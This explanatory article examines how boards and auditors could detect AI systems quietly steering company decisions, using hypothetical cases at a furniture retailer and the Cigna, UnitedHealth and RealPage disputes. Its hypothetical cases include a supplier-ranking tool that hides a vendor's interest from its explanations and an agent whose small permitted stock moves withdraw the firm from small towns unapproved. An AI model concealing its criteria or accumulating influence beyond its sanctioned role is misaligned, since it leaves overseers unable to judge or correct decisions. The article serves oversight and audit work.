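# How boards and auditors could detect AI systems quietly steering firm decisions

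## Who decides in a company and who checks the decisions

Corporate governance is the way a company's owners, directors and managers divide the power to make decisions and check how each of them uses it. It developed when people both prepared and made decisions, but companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the preparation.

Suppose an AI system at a furniture retailer forecasts weak demand in small towns, draws up three options for a three-year plan, and writes a board paper that recommends closing forty stores to pay for a larger online business. The finance team reads the paper, finds no errors and passes it on to the directors. The directors question the chief executive for most of an hour, ask for one change to the timetable and vote in favor. The minutes record that the board considered three options and chose the second.

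Nobody in this story broke a rule, and the plan may be a good one. But the company's records do not make clear who decided to pull the retailer out of small towns. Could a board or an auditor, using ordinary governance tools, tell that an AI system was in effect setting a company's strategy while people kept signing the decisions?

### The people who decide and the people who check

Shareholders own the company. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but they do not run the business. The executives run it under a chief executive, and the directors oversee them as a board. According to *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), effective governance relies on this separation between management, which runs the corporation, and the board, which makes sure that management runs it in the shareholders' interest.

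The division between the board's role and management's is less clear for strategy. The board typically sets the company's direction and decides how much risk it will accept. But according to the position paper on governance roles from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association of people who audit companies from the inside, either the board or management may lead the development of the strategic plan, or they may share the work. So no general rule settles who should have drafted the retailer's plan, and an outsider would have to find out how that company works.

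Several groups check a company's decisions. One is the audit committee, a small group of directors who oversee financial reporting and deal with the auditors on the board's behalf. *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, written by Henderson and Smith for the accounting firm EY, reports that most S&P 500 companies have added some oversight of technology to an existing committee, usually the audit committee. Questions about AI therefore often go to directors who are strongest at reading accounts.

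Internal auditors work for the company, as employees or contractors, and check whether its processes work as intended. They report to the board because the managers whose work they examine could otherwise pressure them. Under the recommendations of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan, and meets with that person without management present.

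The external auditor is a separate accounting firm that examines the annual financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. A clean opinion on the retailer's accounts would mean that the cost of closing forty stores appears in them properly, but the auditor would not have assessed whether closing the stores was wise or where the idea came from.

### The three lines

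Most large organizations use what the IIA calls the Three Lines Model to describe how they divide doing work from checking it. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, a history and critique from a seller of risk-management software. The IIA published its own version in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020, and issued the current text, written mainly for boards, on July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm, explains that the core structure did not change.

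The first line consists of the managers and staff who run the business and are responsible for its risks. At the retailer these are the buyers, the store managers and the planners in finance. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as risk, legal compliance and information security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line. Second-line staff are part of management, and in the IIA's account they are never fully independent of it, whoever they report to. Internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and by declining to vouch for any activity they recently ran.

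In Protecht's shorter version, the first line makes decisions, the second improves their quality, and the third gives assurance about how the company makes them. An AI system that writes plans is a first-line tool on the organization chart, but in practice it also tests assumptions and compares options, which a company might expect its second line to do. If the risk team uses the same system to review the plan, the proposal and the challenge to it come from the same source. The problem extends to the third line, because the IIA recommends AI to internal auditors for several jobs, including monitoring which risks the company's controls cover and building dashboards that combine the findings of all three lines. Using AI this way may well improve auditing, but it also means that a board should ask which systems prepared the checks, as well as which prepared the plan.

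The model also works only as well as the lines communicate, and by the profession's own account they mostly do not communicate enough. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company. In 60% of organizations, work on coordinating the different checks had either not started or was at an early stage; only 9% of respondents reported a mature effort. At a retailer that uses AI for pricing, purchasing and store planning, for example, each function might report that its own system performs well, and nobody would compare the reports and notice that all three systems were favoring the same kind of customer.

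### What reaches the board

According to Larcker and colleagues, management usually presents information at scheduled board and committee meetings, with some contact in between, and directors respond with questions and requests for more. On some matters, directors hire an outside adviser. Unless something looks wrong, the law generally lets them rely on what management gives them. As a result, directors know less about the company than the executives do, sometimes much less. *The Board Monitoring Function* (Kourabas and Tsang, 2025) reports that scholars have long blamed weak monitoring by boards on too little time, too little information, and the wrong mix of people.

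This dependence predates AI. Larcker and colleagues cite a Deloitte study from two decades ago that found a gap between the information directors considered important to company performance and the information they received. A planner in finance who writes a board paper chooses what to include and can explain that choice if a director asks. But if an AI system writes the paper, the executive who presents it may not know what the system left out, and so may answer the director honestly without being able to help.

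Larcker and colleagues write that directors are in a "responsive position" toward management and the way it selects and frames information. If an AI system does the selecting and framing, it gains some of management's advantage over the board, whether or not anyone intended that. Larcker and colleagues expect AI to help boards, however, because directors with their own tools could search company data without waiting for management to present it. That is plausible, though few directors appear to use AI for board work so far.

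### Kinds of AI system

"AI system" covers at least three things that a board would want to keep apart.

A predictive model takes in data and returns a number or a category, such as next month's sofa sales, the price at which a shopper is likely to buy, or the chance that a supplier will deliver late. Its output is narrow, and the company can later compare it with what happened. A generative model produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. It can write a board paper and propose the options in it. Those proposals are harder to score afterward because nobody learns how the options it did not propose would have turned out.

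An agent is a system, today usually built around a generative model, that acts through other software. It can query a database, place an order or send a message, then look at the result and choose its next step. Henderson and Smith give the example of a company trying to keep customers from leaving. Traditionally, data engineers, data scientists, marketing analysts and executives each did part of the work and handed it on, from preparing the data and modeling who would leave to designing a strategy and running the campaign. With agents, they write, the whole process could run at once and continuously, without the handoffs. They count the handoffs as delays, and no doubt many are, but a handoff also gives a second person the chance to look at the work and object to it.

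One system may combine all three. The retailer's planning system might use a predictive model to forecast demand and a generative model to write the options. It might also act as an agent by pulling the sales data and filing the finished paper in the directors' online folder.

Some recent US government documents call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which told federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A federal document about companies' use of SI is therefore about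 their use of AI, and the new name implies no particular level of ability. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. Agencies have not switched completely, and Giella found both terms on their websites.

### How widely companies use it

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function during the previous two. The table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that 17.3% of all US businesses with employees answered yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey period that ended on October 4, 2026. The Bureau then reworded its question to say "Super Intelligence", with little visible effect, and the figure for the period ending November 1 was 25.0%. Use varied more with firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison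 (2026) averaged six successive surveys and put use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, against 21.1% among those with five to nine.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure than the Census. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The two surveys cover different countries and ask different people different questions, and the Census figure includes many very small businesses. These differences help explain the gap.

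Neither number shows how far a firm's decisions rest on AI. The Census Bureau's examples of use range from marketing copy to "forecasting or pricing", and a firm that does any of these would answer yes. Yotzov and colleagues provide slightly more direct evidence. More than two thirds of their executives use AI regularly, but the average is only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. These results are a reason to doubt that AI already runs most companies. They are weaker evidence about its influence, because an executive who never uses AI can still approve a plan that an analyst produced with it.

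### Why an approved system can change

A company that buys AI often sends its requests to the vendor's computers, and the vendor controls which version of the model answers them. Suppose the retailer tested its planning system in January against five years of past sales, and the risk team approved it. In June the vendor switches to a newer model but keeps the same product name. The newer model may forecast better on average but treat sparse data from small towns more cautiously, and therefore rank small-town stores lower. The retailer has changed no settings, and its approval file still describes the January tests of the old model.

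Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version, which postpones the problem until the vendor withdraws that version. A vendor can also change the system without changing the model, for example by editing the standing instructions sent with every request or the outside data the system consults. A predictive model the company built itself is easier to track because it changes only when the company retrains it, although some companies have automated the retraining.

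### The tools

In December the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies should be ready to explain what they have authorized their AI to do and how management stays aware of incidents. The retailer could easily answer these sensible questions by saying that it authorized the system to draft plans and that there were no incidents. But a system can stay within its permissions and still determine what the company does. Boards and auditors have four main tools for noticing this.

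- Internal controls are the processes, such as approvals, spending limits and reconciliations, that give a company reasonable assurance about its operations, its reporting and its compliance with the law.
- Minutes are the formal record of what a board considered and decided, and the first thing an outsider is likely to ask for when a decision goes wrong.
- Model risk management, which banks developed, is the practice of listing the models a firm relies on, validating them, monitoring them and having someone independent challenge them.
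- An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of how an automated system behaves, and with what effects, against criteria that the auditor states in advance.

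## What it means for an AI system to set strategy

A company's strategy is the set of choices that fix its aims, its markets and the large commitments it makes to serve them. The furniture retailer is making strategy when it decides to sell mainly online to people in cities or signs a fifteen-year lease on a warehouse, but not when it picks next spring's cushion colors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making* describes the largest strategic choices as "bet the company" decisions, which change the firm's direction.

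But a lot of strategy forms without a big decision. Clayton M. Christensen and Tara Donovan, in an essay that a strategy blog carried in 2008, describe an "emergent strategy" that builds up from the everyday priorities of middle managers, engineers, salespeople and finance staff. These people mostly see their decisions as tactical at the time.

Intel's exit from memory chips in the 1980s is a well-known example of a company changing strategy without anyone approving the change in advance. Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006) recounts that production managers met every month to divide the factories' capacity among products according to expected sales and gross margins. When Japanese companies started a price war in memory chips, margins fell, and the formula gradually moved capacity to other products. The official strategy lagged behind. According to the consulting firm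 Innosight, memory at one point still took a third of Intel's research spending, and the company had not announced that it was leaving the business. The shift served Intel well, so an unapproved change in strategy is not necessarily bad. Still, a formula drove much of the change, and software can apply a formula far more often than once a month.

Martin (2010), in *The Execution Trap*, argued that drawing a line between strategy and execution "almost guarantees failure". That may be good advice for managers, but a board cannot approve every decision, so it has to draw a line somewhere. The most workable rule is to treat a series of decisions as strategic if together they change the company's aims, markets or large commitments, whatever anyone called them at the time.

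### Formal authority and effective control

Economists commonly distinguish the right to make a decision from control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and defines real authority as effective control over decisions. Formal authority comes from the law, the company's constitution or a delegation of powers. Effective control is the power to determine what the company decides, regardless of who holds the right to decide.

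In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several that look alike at the start. The pairs they have in mind include a board and its management. Each can investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. She could also pick blind, but at least one project would do serious harm, so she accepts his proposal. Before the cost of investigating, her expected return is

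*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the best plan is worth $10 million to the retailer, the directors have a 20% chance of working out which plan it is, the planning staff have a 90% chance, and *α* is 0.8. The directors can expect $7.76 million if they accept proposals they cannot check, and $2 million if they reject them. The staff have effective control when they are informed and the directors are not, which happens in 72 of every 100 such decisions. The directors approve because a better-informed proposer with roughly similar aims will usually do better than they would.

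In the model, superiors also check less as proposals improve, because checking adds less value. A higher chance of being informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the superior. In the retailer's case, raising the directors' chance by ten percentage points is worth $600,000 if the staff are informed half the time, but $280,000 if they are informed 90% of the time. Overload and urgency also reduce checking. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

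Formal authority still somewhat helps a superior who knows little. If one of the possible projects would lose money, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not that project.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this theory and others like it largely predate modern AI and did not consider an AI model as a party. The reason for accepting proposals carries over easily to AI models, because it depends only on how often the proposer is well informed and how well its proposals suit the superior.

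Other parts of the theory apply poorly to AI systems. Aghion and Tirole find a benefit in leaving subordinates some control, because people work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way. An AI system doesn't need this incentive. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model by adding an AI that learns the projects' values at no extra cost. The person working beside it then has less reason to investigate as the AI improves, even when that person makes the final decision. With a simple cost function from their paper, human effort equals 1 − *Eβ*, where *E* is now the AI's chance of being informed and *β* is how well its choice suits the person. If *β* is 0.8, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.28 as *E* rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

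Athey and colleagues mostly assume that an informed AI recommends what its owner wants. When they add bias, people may work harder to avoid the AI's choice. This happens only because people in the model know about the bias, so a hidden bias would give them no reason to be more careful.

The other difference is that a company can recruit, train, promote or dismiss a subordinate, and Aghion and Tirole mention some of these as ways to bring their interests closer together. An AI system has no office or career, and the vendor determines much of its behavior.

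### Four hard cases at one retailer

An AI system can gain effective control by making recommendations, choosing which options people see, acting repeatedly within limits, or setting the criteria for scoring options. Any of these could change the furniture retailer's strategy without anyone breaking a rule.

Recommending is the most familiar way to steer a decision, and it is much older than computers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives an example from Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself, and then had more documents than one person could handle. Secretaries eventually began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the reply in vermilion ink or write a different one, but approving it took a moment, while rejecting it meant working out the matter afresh. Niu concludes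 that the draft in effect became the decision. The analogy illustrates how this can happen, but not how often it does in companies.

In the *routine approval case*, the retailer's planning system recommends every quarter whether to keep or drop each of a hundred product ranges. Range managers approve 94 of the recommendations, most within a minute and without opening the analysis. Over two years, the retailer stops selling solid wood furniture.

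Choosing the options works differently, because the people who make the final decision may still think hard about it. Niu gives the example of the Tang court, where eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. If a report of famine arrived after he had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision, even though nobody had falsified anything. Park's *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final signature.

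In the *filtered options case*, the plan to close forty stores, the planning system drafted eleven plans but sent the board only three, because the template for board papers has room for three. All three closed stores in small towns, so the directors chose freely, but only among plans that did not differ on the main question of whether to close those stores. One of the eight discarded plans would have turned them into small showrooms.

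An AI system's repeated actions within its limits matter most in the functions that companies already delegate. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms have traditionally kept long-term investment and decisions affecting firm-wide strategy at the center, and have very often left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. An AI agent that handles purchasing therefore works in an area where the board expects to see little.

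In the *accumulated decisions case*, an agent at the retailer may adjust prices by up to 5% and move stock between stores without asking. It cuts the small-town stores' stock by 3% a month because sofas sell faster in cities. No single transfer is large enough for anyone to review. After eighteen months, those stores hold about 42% less stock than before, customers have stopped coming, and the retailer has withdrawn from small towns without anyone voting to do so.

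Criteria are harder to see than options, and a company may not have chosen them. In the *concealed aim case*, software ranks the retailer's suppliers. The software's vendor also runs a freight network and earns a fee on each shipment. Suppliers in the network score slightly higher than their prices and delivery records justify. When a buyer asks why a supplier came first, the software's explanation includes price and reliability but omits the network. Within three years, most of the retailer's sofas travel through the network, and leaving it would be expensive.

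Criteria can also come from how a vendor trained a model. Park asked two versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to rank five groups by priority in eight generic business decisions, such as cutting costs or relocating a facility. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the tuned version had been trained further to prepare it for use. The base version ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time, compared with 28% and 42% for the tuned version. The tuned version came hardly any closer to treating the five groups equally.

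Park also tested whether business pressure would change a recommendation. The twenty dilemmas included whether to halt food production when contamination was within legal limits but rising. Without pressure, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini chose the more cautious or considerate option every time. Park then added an appeal to shareholders' interests, a financial crisis or a threat from competitors. Claude's usual answer changed in 1 of the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and GPT's in 15. Many directors would welcome that caution. Both were small models that newer versions have since replaced, and each dilemma was only a few sentences long, so these rates would not carry over to a planning system full of the retailer's data. But the advice did depend on the vendor, and a company that compares vendors only on price and accuracy would not notice the difference.

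### Drift and deliberate steering

The first three cases can all happen without anyone wanting the result. The cause is often role drift, in which a system's use changes in practice while its approval and documentation stay the same. Suppose the retailer's risk team approved the planning system in January to forecast demand. The planners asked it to explain its forecasts in March and to suggest responses in June, and by October it was writing the board paper. The model may not have changed, and the approval file still describes a forecasting tool.

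Niu describes this drift as a shift from a retrieval tool to an "engine of ratification". Park suggests an untested reason why it might reach contested decisions first. When departments disagree about speed and safety, or about whose budget to cut, an AI recommendation can settle the matter without any department having to win the argument. Companies might therefore let AI settle the arguments they most want to avoid, and become worse at having them.

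Among people, too, documents about who holds authority can differ from practice. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, imagines a newly promoted sales director who has the right to approve large discounts, but the sales teams still go to the previous director because they trust that person. Shariff argues that an AI agent has no interest in gaining authority, so power moves to whoever sets its objective and permissions. The framework is an untested proposal by an independent researcher, but it draws attention to decision-makers whom an organization chart may not show.

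The steering could come from an insider, such as the retailer's head of online sales, who could edit the planning system's standing instructions so that growth in online orders counts for more than total profit. It could also come from the vendor, as with the freight network. Or the model may have a tendency that nobody at either company chose, because its training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, but allows that faulty alignment can still cause unwanted behavior. Shariff assumes that an agent pursues only the objective someone configured, so the argument does not cover tendencies that nobody chose.

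The remedy depends on the cause: a new approval for role drift, a different contract or vendor for a vendor's bias, an investigation for an insider's edit, and testing for a tendency in the model. But the cause may not be visible in the decisions, since different causes can lead to the same one, such as closing forty stores. Quiet steering therefore means that an AI system has effective control over decisions that the firm's records attribute to people, whether or not anyone intended it.

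### Testing the definitions

An AI system would hardly ever count as setting strategy if the company had to have given it the right to do so. Kourabas and Tsang conclude that individual directors remain responsible for the board's decisions even when they use AI, and in all four cases at the retailer the people keep their formal authority. Whether directors who approve proposals in this way have abdicated their duties is a separate, legal question.

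Autonomy is also a poor test. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, separates the decisions an agent is permitted to make from how independently it makes them in practice. A test of independence would catch the retailer's stock agent, but it would miss the planning system because each of that system's proposals needs a signature. It would also wrongly include software that reorders light bulbs.

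A company can often calculate the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people adopt, from its logs, but this rate doesn't measure how many decisions the recommendations changed. In the routine approval case, managers accepted 94 of the 100 recommended ranges. If they would have chosen the same range as the system in 90 cases without seeing its recommendations, it may have changed as few as 4 decisions (94 minus 90). If they would have chosen the same range in only 60, it changed at least 34.

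These totals are minimums, because some managers may have reacted against the system and rejected recommendations that matched their own first choice. If all six rejections were of this kind, the totals rise to 16 and 46. In these two examples alone, the influence rate, which is the share of decisions that would have been different without the recommendation, could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 46%, even though the acceptance rate is 94% in both.

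A high acceptance rate may even mean that the managers are steering the system. Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of how often superiors overrule subordinates must be corrected for self-censorship, because subordinates do not propose what they expect their superiors to reject. Software that learns from past approvals can produce the same pattern. If managers reject every plan to drop leather sofas, the system may stop proposing such plans, and the acceptance rate will rise because the system has adapted to the managers.

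The influence rate is a better measure, but it is harder to obtain because someone has to make a sample of decisions without the system. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. After three years of approving recommendations, the managers may have forgotten how to judge a product range, and their blind decisions would no longer show what the retailer would have done without AI. A simple count also ignores the importance of each decision, so a cushion range counts as much as a warehouse lease.

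A deeper problem is that a system can change many decisions by being right. Suppose the retailer's buyers have always ordered too much garden furniture, and better forecasts change 34 of their next 100 orders. The influence rate is 34%, but the buyers know where the advice came from, can compare it with past sales and can ignore it. They also chose the aim of avoiding unsold stock. This is decision support, and it would be odd to call it a loss of control.

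An AI system's influence on a decision counts as a loss of control only when at least one of three conditions is not met. People need to know that the system shaped the decision, and enough about its reasons and omissions to judge them. They need to be able to refuse. And people with the authority to choose the criteria need to have chosen them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reaches a similar view through organizational economics, arguing that what happens to authority depends on who can evaluate the outputs, recognize exceptions and bear responsibility.

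People must be able to refuse in practice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people may rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack the "time, context or skills" to make an adequate one. Niu adds that managers have an incentive to defer, because a manager who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can point to its good record.

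| Case | Acceptance rate | Influence | What people lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine approval | High | Unknown without blind decisions | Knowledge of the reasons, and often the time to refuse |
| Filtered options | Says little, because every option came from the system | Large if the board would have chosen a discarded plan | Knowledge of the discarded plans |
| Accumulated decisions | None, because nobody has to accept anything | Small in each decision, large in total | An occasion to refuse |
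| Concealed aim | May look normal | Perhaps few decisions, but all in one direction | A choice of the criteria |

Boards seldom meet these conditions when they deal with people, either. Directors do not see the plans that a finance team threw away, and a consultant's favorite criteria may be just as hard to detect as an AI system's. By this standard, some finance directors already set strategy. But a board can question a finance director and dismiss one who misled it. With an AI system, an auditor could instead run the retailer's store plan repeatedly, changing one fact at a time, much as Park put each version of each dilemma to a model fifty times. That works only if the retailer has kept the inputs and the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

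## Evidence that recommendations turn into decisions

Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's decisions without its software, so the best public evidence comes from internal records obtained by reporters, lawyers and Senate investigators. These records concern the health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealthcare, and RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. In each case, critics say that people approved decisions the software had in effect already made, which the companies deny. As of August 2026, both insurance cases were still in progress, and RealPage had agreed to settle with the US government without a finding of wrongdoing.

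These disputes are about medical bills, nursing care and rents, and none is about a company's strategy. But they show what kinds of records can reveal who has effective control.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had sped up this review with software. The software compares claims with a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness. It sends mismatches to a doctor, who can sign the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

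At that speed, all 300,000 refusals would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours. The counts for individual doctors came from monthly scorecards that Cigna sent its doctors to show how quickly they were clearing cases. Cigna therefore already had the evidence, and an internal auditor could have asked for it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a patients' lawsuit, the company disputed the 1.2-second figure and said that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some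 services are medically necessary.

Courthouse News reported in 2025 that the judge dismissed the patients' main claim but let two others go forward for some of them, because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients, so a verdict is a long way off.

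Even if the 1.2 seconds is accurate, it does not show that software set Cigna's policy. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated in a presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience", and it went on to add the test. The doctors may have lost effective control over individual claims to the managers who wrote the list. PxDx is also more than a decade old and much simpler than the AI systems companies now buy.

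Appeals were a poor check on the refusals. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, and former employees said that many people would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the refusal of a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't prove that a company's decisions are good, and neither does a high acceptance rate.

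### UnitedHealth's forecasts of nursing stays

UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans get their Medicare benefits. In 2020 its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. The naviHealth tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on the experience of similar patients.

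In 2023 patients and their heirs sued, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage. Most of their claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court therefore has to settle whether the people with formal authority really decided, which is nearly the same question a board would ask about its own company.

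In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition* (2026), UnitedHealth Group responds that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot refuse it. Only about 122 doctors can refuse it, the company says, and they review each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. It says the coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan the patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to stay.

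The use of the tool for review dates matters because at each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor, who may end coverage. If a short forecast leads to an early review, the patient risks a refusal sooner. The forecast could thus influence when the decision about coverage comes up, even if the doctor then makes it independently. The company says that coordinators are responsible for the dates and use their clinical judgment.

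Reporters have described much stronger pressure to follow the forecasts. The health news site STAT found that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Clinicians would have had more freedom if the goal applied to the average across many patients. The lawsuit also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide".

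If the allegations are true, the employees agreed with the forecasts because their managers required it, and would have done so even if the forecasts were bad. Athey and colleagues' model, in which people investigate less as the AI improves, would not explain this deference. An auditor who found close agreement between forecasts and decisions would need to read the staff's performance targets before concluding anything about the tool's accuracy.

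In one case the forecast appears in a doctor's written reasons. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited an estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The refusal followed two days later. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes what appears to be the same case, from June 2019. The patient's lawyer said the refusal came on the seventeenth day. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the case is weak evidence of how its doctors work now.

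In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also hand over records about the pay, evaluation and discipline of the coordinators and doctors, and about any review of the tool by its internal AI Review Board. Some of the records go back to 2017 so that the patients can compare practices before and after the tool arrived.

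The court did not require the source code, data or rules behind the tool, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That seems sensible for the wider question too, since code can show how a tool produces a forecast but not whether a nurse felt free to ignore it. The case was still open in August 2026, when UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) announced that the company would ask to amend its answer.

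### UnitedHealthcare's own test

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from three insurers for an October 2024 report. These included minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee that decided which treatments would need approval in advance. In March 2021 the committee saw a presentation on a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the April minutes, early tests had sped up handling and produced "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more refusals. The committee tentatively approved the model in May.

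A test like this comes close to measuring the influence rate. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still decided whether to refuse. But they refused more often when they used the model.

According to the minutes, the company validated the increase by finding evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the software helped correct the reviewers' mistakes, as decision support should. However, UnitedHealthcare checked its own refusals, and it saves money when it refuses care. An independent body can check refusals, as the health department's inspector general did for a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019. It found that the insurers should have approved 13% of them. Those refusals predate this model, so insurers were already refusing care they should have covered.

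In April the committee approved a second tool, which points clinicians to the important evidence in a patient's file. The minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". When members asked whether it could introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying that the evidence was acceptable. This answered only part of the question, because a reviewer can check the evidence the tool points to but has to read the rest of the file to find what it missed. That reading could use up the six to ten minutes the tool had cut from each review.

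The subcommittee's figures also show that an average can hide a large change. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7% for care after a hospital stay, and from 1.4% to 12.6% for skilled nursing facilities. Its refusal rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so a director who saw just that number would have had no reason to ask about the larger increases.

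The cause of the increase is less clear. In 2022, naviHealth managed the nursing requests for a full year for the first time, but the pandemic had also disrupted the rules for admission. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions about admissions. Notes in a company presentation from January 2022 describe coordinators using it to determine the best place for a patient, but the company says the notes are wrong if they suggest that the tool made those decisions. The notes could reflect role drift or just bad wording. In its 2026 memorandum, the company says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of these advance reviews since May 2023, which suggests that some did earlier.

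### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage's software recommends rents to apartment landlords. The federal government and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleges that the software used competing landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases and renewal offers, and that RealPage and the landlords knew it would align rents.

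The complaint also describes how recommended rents became actual rents. Landlords could decline a recommendation, but according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), RealPage allegedly made declining difficult and time-consuming and encouraged landlords to turn on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. In a separate lawsuit, tenants allege that the software recorded each client's acceptance rate and which employees had asked to deviate from a price. They also allege, as ProPublica reported, that some property managers' pay depended on compliance.

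RealPage called the government's claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). The company had said earlier that its software only suggests rents and that customers accept the suggestions less than 50% of the time (Bloomberg Government, *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*). If that figure is accurate, it is good evidence that customers were not rubber-stamping the suggestions. Some landlords may have ignored advice that would have earned them more money.

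But even a rejected recommendation can influence a rent. Suppose a landlord would have charged $1,850 for an apartment, sees a recommendation of $2,000 and settles on $1,980. The landlord has rejected the recommendation, but the rent is $130 higher because of it.

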